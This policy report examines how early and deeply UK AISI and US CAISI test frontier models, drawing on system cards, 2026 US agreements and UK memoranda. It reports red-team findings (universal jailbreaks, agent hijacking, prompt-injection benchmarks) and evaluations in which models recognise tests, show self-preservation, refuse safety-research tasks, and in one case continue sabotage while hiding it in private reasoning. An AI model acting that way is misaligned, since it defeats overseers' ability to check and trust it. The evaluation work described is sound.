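Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of voluntary work that started with consultations and grew into a partnership in which both institutes had access to Anthropic's systems "at various stages of model development". On its own, this phrase could include a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, but it could also mean a model a month before release, then a week before, and then the public version. "Systems" is also broad, since it can mean the filters around a model as well as the model.

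Most of Anthropic's examples concern those filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers and uses to detect and block jailbreaks. The institutes tested several early versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and later versions as Anthropic improved them. They found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic patched some of them. After the testers found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works for many harmful requests, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of patching that one weakness.

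Developers often build classifiers late and can test them on a model already on sale, so an early test of a classifier isn't necessarily an early test of the model. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so any classifier test on it after that was at stage 4 for the model, even if the classifier was new.

Anthropic also gave the institutes several variants of its models, ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, as well as helpful-only versions. Testers could work out an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against stronger defences. Anthropic at one point calls the unprotected versions "base models". It almost certainly meant models without filters, because it was contrasting them with versions that had more defences, though in technical writing the term usually means a pretrained model before any post-training. Anthropic could have made all of these variants from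 a model that had finished training.

The statement is therefore good evidence that the institutes had access at several points, including before release, and that they saw safeguards while Anthropic was still building them. It is weak evidence that they received a checkpoint from unfinished training. Anthropic was writing about misuse, so it might have left out checkpoint tests done for other purposes. But it was also advertising how deep the cooperation went, so it had reason to mention any access to a model still in training.

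The institutes' own announcements don't show how far into development access reached. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI helped both companies find security problems. Neither announcement mentions a stage of training.

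### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), published the same day as Anthropic's statement, gives more specific dates. UK AISI started attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI did not tie the work to any one launch.

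UK AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would test it again. OpenAI supplied the prototypes, along with helpful-only models and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let UK AISI read the reasoning of its monitors, which are models that check for dangerous content. This reasoning can show a tester why an attack failed. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that UK AISI could probe others separately, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

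The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to its policy enforcement and, in some cases, more training for its classifiers. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the attacker.

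UK AISI's findings clearly reached OpenAI early enough to change its safeguards before launch, but it is less clear whether UK AISI had access to GPT-5 during training. The work began about three months before GPT-5's release, when OpenAI may well still have been post-training the model. However, OpenAI's account doesn't identify the model behind the prototype safeguards in May, and a developer can build a monitor around an older model and transfer it to the new one later. The extra training that OpenAI mentions was for the classifiers, not for GPT-5. Access at stage 2 is plausible, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish it.

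OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped the team understand how the system was built, and CAISI then tested the released product. It found two previously unknown security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. When CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI apparently found the flaws at stage 4, although what it had learned about the system at stage 3 probably helped.

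### Which versions the institutes received

The safety documents that developers publish with new models, usually called system cards, often give more detail about the tested version. The table draws on these documents, the two September accounts and UK AISI's own publications. "Not given" means the developer or institute left the detail out when describing the test. "Not checked" means the detail may well be public.

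| Model | Institute | Version tested | Form of access | Time allowed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | US AISI and UK AISI | Not given | Independent tests of dangerous abilities | Not given | Probably 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 safeguards (2025) | CAISI and UK AISI | Several early classifiers, on protected and unprotected models | Helpful-only versions, classifier scores, internal documents | Ongoing, dates not given | 3 and 4 |
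| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | CAISI | Early access, then the released product | Security testing | Not checked | 3 and 4 |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 safeguards (2025) | UK AISI | Safeguard prototypes; model versions not checked | Helpful-only models, monitors' reasoning, safeguards switched off selectively | May to August | 3, possibly 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | "Late pre-deployment" snapshot | Tests of conduct in simulated scenarios | About a week at most before release | 3, possibly late 2 |
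| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | UK AISI | Pre-release snapshot and, apparently, an earlier checkpoint | Tests of conduct with full reasoning visible | Not given | 3, possibly late 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | "Early snapshot" | Open-ended tests of conduct | Three working days | Probably late 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | Not given | Biology and cyber tests with other US agencies | One week for each field | Probably 3 |
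| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | UK AISI | Pre-release snapshots | Tests of conduct with reasoning visible | No dates in UK AISI's web summary | 3, possibly late 2 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | UK AISI | Not checked | Tests of cyber abilities and safeguards | Not checked | Not checked |
| GPT-6, Gemini and later Claude models | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

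The first row is the least informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the two institutes jointly did "pre-deployment testing" on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous abilities. That phrase doesn't specify the stage, but stage 3 is the best guess because both institutes had mostly worked at that stage in 2024.

The word "early" is poor evidence that testers got access early in training, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. Anthropic wrote that it had shared "late pre-deployment snapshots" with UK AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, but UK AISI's summary of its findings, reprinted in the card, refers to "an early snapshot". That phrase is in square brackets, which normally mark an editor's substitution, so it may not be UK AISI's own wording. The two descriptions are compatible, since a snapshot can be earlier than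 the released version but still late in training. UK AISI got access on 22 September and Anthropic released the model that month, so UK AISI had at most eight days before release. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic uses "early snapshots" for versions that its staff tried during "late-stage training".

UK AISI called its findings on Sonnet 4.5 preliminary. Remarks about being in a test appeared in 16.6% of cases with the snapshot, compared with 3.5% with the older Sonnet 4. Self-preserving behavior was about half as frequent as with Sonnet 4. Anthropic found no significant differences between the shared snapshots and the released model on the traits that it or the testers had studied, so little training probably remained.

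UK AISI seems to have used two successive versions of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research. The tested model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, and each task gave it chances to do the work badly on purpose. A second model played the user and made up the results of any tools the tested model called. They found no sabotage, but the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to help with safety research.

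Souly and colleagues say they based some of their scenarios on interactions with "an earlier checkpoint" of the Opus 4.5 snapshot. This is better evidence of repeated access than Anthropic's general phrase, because it concerns a particular model. But they date neither version, so the two could be days or months apart, and both could come from late post-training. For one comparison, they used the released Opus 4.5 because of "availability issues" with the snapshot. They expected this to make little difference, since the released model and the snapshot had scored very similarly on related measures, which suggests that at least the main snapshot was close to final. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes the work as part of an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic, which would make it easier to get a second version.

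### Three days with Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the most precise account of timing. In it, UK AISI wrote that it had tested an "early snapshot" over three working days and found no sabotage of safety research. The snapshot refused safety research tasks in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5, and mentioned being tested in 2.3%, compared with 11.0%. But when UK AISI asked it which of two conversations was a test, it answered correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Because the snapshot was better at recognising tests but less likely to mention them, its good behaviour in a test is less reassuring.

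UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model too. The snapshot it tested must therefore have been a different version, and Anthropic had probably done more post-training in between. UK AISI probably had access while post-training was still running, which makes this the best-documented case of access at stage 2. Anthropic may have already finished training when it handed over the snapshot, but a developer with the final weights would have little reason to give testers an older version for a short test before release.

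UK AISI's snapshot probably came from very late in stage 2, however. Apollo Research received what it also called an "early checkpoint" on 24 January and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model in February. If UK AISI's snapshot dated from about the same time, it came from the last few weeks before release. Three days would also have left Anthropic little time to retrain the model if UK AISI had found a serious problem.

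Short access can prevent a tester from reaching a conclusion, as happened to Apollo. Its first tests found no extreme misconduct, but the model's output so often mentioned that it was being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much without designing new experiments. Designing them would have taken a long time, so Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment.

CAISI had longer, spending a week on biology and a week on cyberattacks with other parts of the US government. In the cyber tests, the model tried hundreds of challenges on its own and helped experts with real tasks. The work revealed previously unknown flaws in existing software, which CAISI planned to report to the software's maintainers. Anthropic didn't name the version CAISI tested. Evaluations in the card used the final snapshot unless otherwise stated, so this was probably stage 3.

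### The April 2026 study and later models

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* extended the earlier study to pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, with the already released Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for comparison. The researchers used 297 scenarios and again found no model that started sabotaging research of its own accord. They added a test in which a model takes over a task that another model has already begun to sabotage, and can either point out and correct the sabotage or continue it. Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

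The most worrying result depended on access to the models' reasoning. In the cases where Mythos Preview carried on, its private reasoning conflicted with its visible output 65% of the time, for instance by planning sabotage while presenting the work as harmless. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5–8%. A tester who saw only the output would have missed this difference. But UK AISI could also have measured it on a finished model, so the result isn't evidence that the snapshots came from early in training.

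"Pre-release" is also a less useful label for Mythos Preview than for an ordinary product, because Anthropic never made the model generally available and gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, published on 7 April, Anthropic wrote that staff had been able to use an early version since 24 February. The company therefore used the model internally for six weeks before announcing it. It also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, for tests of cyber abilities, weapons knowledge, manipulation and loss of control. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes some of the cyber tests, in which the model did significantly better than its predecessors on simulated multi-step attacks.

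UK AISI also continued to work with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute found that GPT-5.5 reached a similar level to Mythos Preview and completed a simulated attack on a company network that had no active defences. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a section on UK AISI's tests of the model's cyber safeguards. UK AISI also lists Google DeepMind as a partner, so the lack of detail about Gemini in the table doesn't mean the institute had no access to it.

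Access also did not get steadily earlier. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

### Deep access without early access

The accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe deep access much more clearly than early access, and the two didn't always occur together. OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only models and the reasoning of its monitors, which few outsiders see. But in their sabotage study, Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of an unreleased Claude model but not that of GPT-5, which was already on sale.

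Souly and colleagues found that GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, while the snapshot of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 was less suspicious. They warn that they had less insight into GPT-5 because it might have had such suspicions in reasoning they could not see, and because it tended to write less text when it used tools. More time with GPT-5, or an older checkpoint of it, would not have solved this.

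Access to one company's system can be deeper for some parts than for others. UK AISI had access to the Claude models' full reasoning, but it also needed an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to build a realistic test. The researchers reconstructed the tool by intercepting and studying the requests it sent to Anthropic.

Testers can influence a safeguard until the developer stops changing it, which can be after the model's own training ends. UK AISI's work with OpenAI came early enough to do this, even if GPT-5's weights were nearly final. But weekly meetings about filters do not let an institute influence how the model itself is trained. For that, it would need access to the model while substantial training remained.

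### What developers do with their own checkpoints

Anthropic's own staff test models much earlier and more often than either institute is known to have done. For Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the company tested several snapshots from different points in training, as well as the final release candidates, for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. The snapshots included models that had been through its broad safety training and helpful-only versions that had not.

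Different snapshots were best at different things. One might do better on biology and another on hacking or autonomous work, so Anthropic used the highest score from any snapshot for each area in its overall assessment. If a May snapshot scored 60 in biology and 40 in hacking, and a June snapshot scored 50 and 55, the assessment would use 60 and 55. An institute that received only the June snapshot would get a lower biology score than Anthropic, even if it ran the same test without mistakes.

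The officials who decided which level of protection Opus 4.6 needed considered trends during training as well as the release candidates' scores. Developers can also use early results to change the model. During the fine-tuning of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's experts passed their findings to the people training it, who then improved the behaviour of later versions.

Anthropic had more access to Sonnet 4.5's development than UK AISI did. UK AISI found that the snapshot it received often remarked on being tested, but it could not tell from that snapshot when the habit had developed. Anthropic had records of the model's behaviour during training, and used other models to summarise a sizeable share of the behaviour from the later stages, including the period when the habit emerged. It searched the summaries for signs of concealment, distress and other problems, and staff then read the suspicious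 cases.

Even this is mostly evidence about testing in stage 2. The snapshots Anthropic describes were either safety-trained or helpful-only versions, and developers usually make both in post-training. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that "early indications" in training suggested very strong abilities. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's conduct before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. It describes this review as internal. An institute with access during training might have helped with such a decision, because the model could have done damage inside the company long before any release.

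An institute can also contribute to testing during training without seeing the model, by helping to build a benchmark that the developer runs. On its Transparency Hub, a web page that summarises its safety tests, Anthropic (2026) reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with UK AISI and CAISI. It measures how often an attacker can take over an AI agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% of the time against Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. A developer could run this benchmark on every checkpoint, but the institute would depend on the developer to run it properly and report bad results.

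### "Early model checkpoints" for private evaluators

OpenAI says more about its terms for private evaluators than about those for the institutes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that since GPT-4, outside organisations have evaluated "early model checkpoints" before deployment. For GPT-5, evaluators also received some of OpenAI's own results and versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's reasoning directly.

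Access to early checkpoints sounds like access during training, but OpenAI does not explain how early they were. As with Anthropic's "early snapshots", "early" may mean little more than "before the final version". OpenAI wrote that o1's red teamers had snapshots from different stages of training, but it has not said the same about these checkpoints. By default, it gives evaluators models that are "intended to be public or production-ready", and it provides deeper access only when an evaluation needs it.

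Private evaluators can also affect a developer's work without receiving a checkpoint. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be dangerous, to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do with them. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside reviewers. It changed the fine-tuning process in response to some of their recommendations and explained publicly why it rejected others.

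In return, evaluators must accept strict confidentiality terms. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay them, but payment never depends on a particular result. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, confidential information includes unreleased models, their "versions and snapshots", their outputs and the terms of the contract itself. A version counts as unreleased if it is not publicly available on the planned publication date. Developers almost never release checkpoints from the middle of training, so these would stay confidential even after the finished model is released. One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years except for trade secrets, which a developer could plausibly argue include details of its training.

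These clauses make it harder to interpret the lack of published reports about access during training. An evaluator who had studied a checkpoint halfway through post-training might need OpenAI's written permission to reveal that the checkpoint existed. OpenAI lists its work with CAISI and UK AISI separately, so the institutes may have negotiated different terms. But if their agreements contain similar clauses, the institutes could have had earlier access than any public document shows.

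## What do the 2026 US agreements and testing framework cover?

In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with three more companies and disclosed that it had renegotiated its two 2024 agreements. In June, President Trump ordered a separate framework for early access to models with strong hacking abilities, which officials completed in August and have kept secret. The public descriptions of both arrangements give the timing of access as time before a model's release, and none includes a commitment to provide a checkpoint from a training run in progress.

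### Agreements with five developers

CAISI's new partners in May were Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy for the industry. MeriTalk identifies these partnerships as the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST did not say which terms had changed, so the parties could have added or dropped a clause on access during training without outsiders knowing.

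The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before they are "publicly available", assess them after deployment and do other research. As in 2024, the dividing line is public release, so a test could count as pre-release even if selected customers already had the model. The other research could include work on checkpoints, but it could just as easily mean designing a benchmark. NIST also wrote that the agreements were flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. That flexibility might let CAISI ask for a mid-training checkpoint without a new agreement, but it might equally let a company refuse.

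By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The total may include testing both before and after release, since NIST gave it right after a sentence about both kinds. NIST did not name any of the models.

### Why an unreleased model may be a finished one

A developer may hold back a fully trained model for many reasons, such as that it is still building the filters, wants the model only for its own staff, or considers it too dangerous to sell. Suppose a developer fixes a model's weights on 1 March and then uses the model only internally. If CAISI tests it in May, the test covers an unreleased model but takes place at least two months after training ended.

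Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, fits this description fairly well. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had been discussing the model with American officials. It may be one of the models NIST had in mind, though that is a guess. NIST's phrase would also fit a checkpoint from a training run still in progress. The words "state-of-the-art" make this reading less likely, though still possible, because a model usually needs post-training before it beats the best existing models at difficult tasks.

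According to the announcement, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which deepens CAISI's access but is not a sign that it comes early. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. These agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

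Classified testing lets officials use questions about weapons and cyberattacks that they could not show to a company. But it probably makes repeated testing during training harder, since officials would have to bring each new checkpoint into a secure system or connect to it securely.

### What the June order covers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials.

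The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The order's text does show that the danger it covers is hacking, so a model with alarming capabilities in biology but mediocre hacking skills would seem to fall outside it. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

The same agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Developers could use it to ask the government whether "model(s) under development" were covered, give the government access to covered models, and help choose the trusted partners who would get those models early.

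"Under development" is the only phrase in the section that clearly includes a model still in training, but it applies to deciding whether a model is covered, not to the access that follows. The order doesn't require a developer to ask whether its model is covered at any particular time, or to hand over a checkpoint when it asks. Officials might run their benchmark on a checkpoint or rely on the developer's own test results.

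The answer could also go out of date. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns that post-training can change what a model can do without using much computing power, so a threshold based on computing power would miss the change. A test of ability could also miss it if officials run the test only once, because a model might fall below the threshold after pretraining and exceed it after two months of reinforcement learning.

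For covered models, the order provides for access "for a period of up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release them to "other trusted partners". Because 30 days is a maximum, two days of access would also fit the wording. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days.

The period ends at release to partners. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, public release typically comes after the partner phase, so the government may first see a model more than 30 days before the public does. The order's period therefore ends slightly earlier than the one in CAISI's agreements, which runs until public availability.

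The order also states that it does not create a mandatory licensing system. According to Just Security, creating one lawfully would have required either an existing statute, which the order does not rely on, or a new law from Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers may decline to take part in a voluntary system, and that the criteria may be too narrow or the review too short to find the risks.

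### The August framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed selected companies at the White House three days later. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) quotes no text from the framework. A White House official described voluntary tests of AI models' hacking ability but did not immediately explain the metrics or how the government would report results. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported that the administration would give details only to the companies taking part.

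Even those companies may not have a copy. They had seen a draft and sent back changes, but Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reports that the White House did not let them scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting, and that some were essentially relying on memory.

Public knowledge of the contents therefore comes mostly from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.

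Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, writes that officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints. If this is right, the framework targets stage 3, the near-final model before release. This is a second-hand account of an unpublished document, but it is consistent with the order, which also sets its timing by counting back from release.

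Officials may prefer to test a launch-ready model because the results are more likely to apply to the version customers get, and because one version is easier to secure than a series of checkpoints.

The reported instruction leaves it partly unclear what happens earlier. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) predicted that the framework would set out how developers would ask about models under development. The final version may still contain such a procedure. For example, officials could discuss an unfinished model in the spring and receive it in the summer.

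Nolan also reports that officials would hold submitted models in high-security environments, log access in detail and limit their use by "employees". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. That would be notable because companies often use a model internally for weeks before release. But the word might refer to government employees, since the order calls for protection against insider risks when the government has access to a model.

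### Secrecy and CAISI's smaller role

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so classification alone doesn't explain why the framework is secret. Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists supporting papers for a preliminary injunction, an early court order that would apply while the case continued. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. The Information reported that the administration later refused to produce key documents, in a letter from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

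Conner therefore could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to UK AISI because it depends on American companies for most of the models it tests.

It is also unclear how the framework relates to CAISI's agreements. In May, NIST described CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. A month later, the order gave other agencies the leading roles and asked them only to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director. Nolan reported in August that various administration officials, rather than a single agency, would run the reviews.

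CAISI may still do much of the technical work. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* says people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, and CAISI had more experience with those than most agencies. But CAISI may not decide when testing starts. A developer could have an agreement with CAISI that permits early access, and the White House could still tell it to wait until the model is ready to launch. The White House later asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, which also suggests that decisions were moving away from NIST.

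The public gets less information about testing under these arrangements than it did in late 2024, when the two institutes published detailed scores for two models within weeks of their release. The June order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't mention the public. CAISI's earlier agreements also made no provision for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

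### What testers could do in 30 days

UK AISI's 2024 test tiers help show how much testing 30 days would allow. Under the institute's plan, light tests take one to two weeks. The standard tier adds manual work and new methods of attack, and also takes one to two weeks. The deepest tests take "several weeks". A worrying result in one tier leads to the next, so the tiers normally run one after another.

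Suppose a developer plans to release a model to trusted partners on 30 September and gives the government the full 30 days, starting on 31 August. If "several weeks" means three or four, the schedule looks like this:

| Tier | Fast schedule | Slow schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 31 August to 7 September | 31 August to 14 September |
| Standard | 7 to 14 September | 14 to 28 September |
| Deepest | 14 September to 5 October | 28 September to 26 October |
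| Finish compared with release to partners | 5 days late | 26 days late |

The first two tiers fit, though the developer has only two days to respond to the results on the slow schedule. The deepest tests don't fit on either schedule. Testers could start all three tiers at once and finish by 28 September, but they would do the most expensive work before knowing whether the model needed it. The 90 days in the May draft would have left room for all three tiers, with 34 days to spare even on the slow schedule.

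A partner phase would help somewhat. With a public release on 12 October, the deepest tests would finish a week before release on the fast schedule and two weeks after it on the slow one. CAISI may also follow a different timetable. It spent one week testing Claude Opus 4.6 on biology and one on cyberattacks, so 30 days would be generous by that standard.

The window would open late in the model's development. By 31 August the developer would almost certainly have finished pretraining, because it would need time before release for post-training, safeguards and its own tests. Post-training might still be running, which would put the first tests in late stage 2. Later tests would probably fall in stage 3.

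Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced for selected partners on 7 April 2026, provides a rough check on this. By 8 March, thirty days before the announcement, Anthropic's staff had had access to an early version for 12 days. A tester starting on 8 March might have seen some post-training but would have missed pretraining and the start of internal use.

The reported instruction to submit launch-ready models could shorten the window in practice. If the developer in the example fixes the weights on 20 September and submits the model only then, testers have ten days before its release to partners. They could finish the light tests, and perhaps the standard ones if they hurried. To use the full 30 days, they would have to accept a less finished model, unless the developer held the finished one for a month before releasing it to partners.

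### How voluntary is the system?

The government intervened in two releases in June, before it had finished the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology to foreigners, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. They returned on 1 July, according to Conner.

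The second intervention was a request. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, instead of launching it publicly. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, citing a Politico report, says that OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model.

In Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability, and warned against making such oversight permanent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

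The administration says its testing programme is voluntary. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cyber defence and keep the country ahead in AI. In the order, the administration promises to collaborate with companies and disclaims licensing, and officials still called the tests voluntary in August. They cited national security for the action against Anthropic. On this account, export controls are a separate power that the government would have even without a testing framework.

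Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's actions amount to licensing in practice. Conner accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos and that no single step created a licence, but argues that the steps together had that effect. The government stopped one company from distributing its models, two weeks later asked another to limit a launch, and then approved the wider release. After that, Conner argues, a company could hardly treat a government request as optional. Conner also made the case in Lawfare in October.

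This view has support beyond Conner's progressive think tank. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that the order had really established an involuntary approval system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told Nolan that the administration was heading for something more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

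Some critics think the system that emerged in June lacks even the safeguards of ordinary licensing. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called it opaque and "almost vibes-based". A normal licensing law would set out what a company must show and usually let it challenge a refusal, but under this system a company doesn't know the standard in advance.

The framework is legally voluntary, since no known rule penalises a developer for declining to submit a model. But "voluntary" poorly describes the choice developers faced after June, at least for closed models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request two weeks after the action against Anthropic, so that action probably played a part. Conner cannot prove that fear of export controls made OpenAI agree, however, and the company gave a different reason. The Congressional Research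 Service, which takes no side, also suggests that Congress consider how the action might affect companies' compliance.

All of this pressure concerned release. Commerce acted against models that Anthropic had already launched, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit who could use a model that was ready to launch. No public account of either case describes an order to stop training, a demand for a checkpoint or a request to watch a training run. The government showed that it could delay the sale of a finished model, but this doesn't establish that it can examine a model during training.

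The threat of a delayed release could still indirectly affect access during training. A developer that has spent months on a model has a reason to find out early whether officials will object, and might offer them a checkpoint so that it can fix problems before the launch date. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which shut down Anthropic's models. A developer might fear that bad results from an early checkpoint would lead to restrictions on the finished product, and so share nothing until its safeguards are ready. Officials reportedly prefer launch-ready models, which makes waiting easier because a company that waits is still doing what they asked.

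## What are Britain's terms, and how dependable has its access been?

UK AISI mostly tests American companies' models, so it needs those companies' cooperation and, since 2026, the American government's tolerance. The British government has published memoranda with three developers. None is legally binding, and only one mentions access to models. In September 2026 Anthropic launched a model without first letting UK AISI test it, which its published memorandum did not prohibit.

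### What the memoranda promise

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), UK AISI's parent ministry, signed the earliest of the three in February 2025. Most of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) concerns public services, scientific research and economic data. One sentence covers UK AISI. Under it, the two sides "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and will work together to reduce those risks. The word "continue" suggests an existing arrangement, and UK AISI had tested two Claude models in 2024, but the memorandum doesn't give the arrangement's terms.

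DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published that July, is more tentative. Cooperation under it "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI and research on safety and safeguards. The memorandum mentions training and evaluating models only in its section on infrastructure, as skills that Britain wants to strengthen at home, which is unrelated to letting officials examine OpenAI's own training runs.

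UK AISI had by then been testing OpenAI's safeguards for about two months, but the memorandum doesn't mention that work. The lack of any mention of testing in a memorandum is therefore poor evidence that no testing takes place, though it does mean the developer has made no public promise to continue.

Google DeepMind went further in December 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company is to provide UK AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum doesn't define "technical", though the word suggests deeper access than a customer gets. "Priority" suggests that UK AISI comes ahead of someone else, but it doesn't fix a date relative to training or release. The same document promises British scientists "priority access" to tools such as AlphaGenome, which already existed, so "priority"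 need not mean access to anything unfinished.

The access clause also appears in a sentence about joint research, which could use either a mid-training checkpoint, to study how a behaviour develops, or a model already on sale. The two sides also plan to exchange information about "indicators of accelerating AI progress", which could give UK AISI some idea of what is happening in training even if it never receives a checkpoint.

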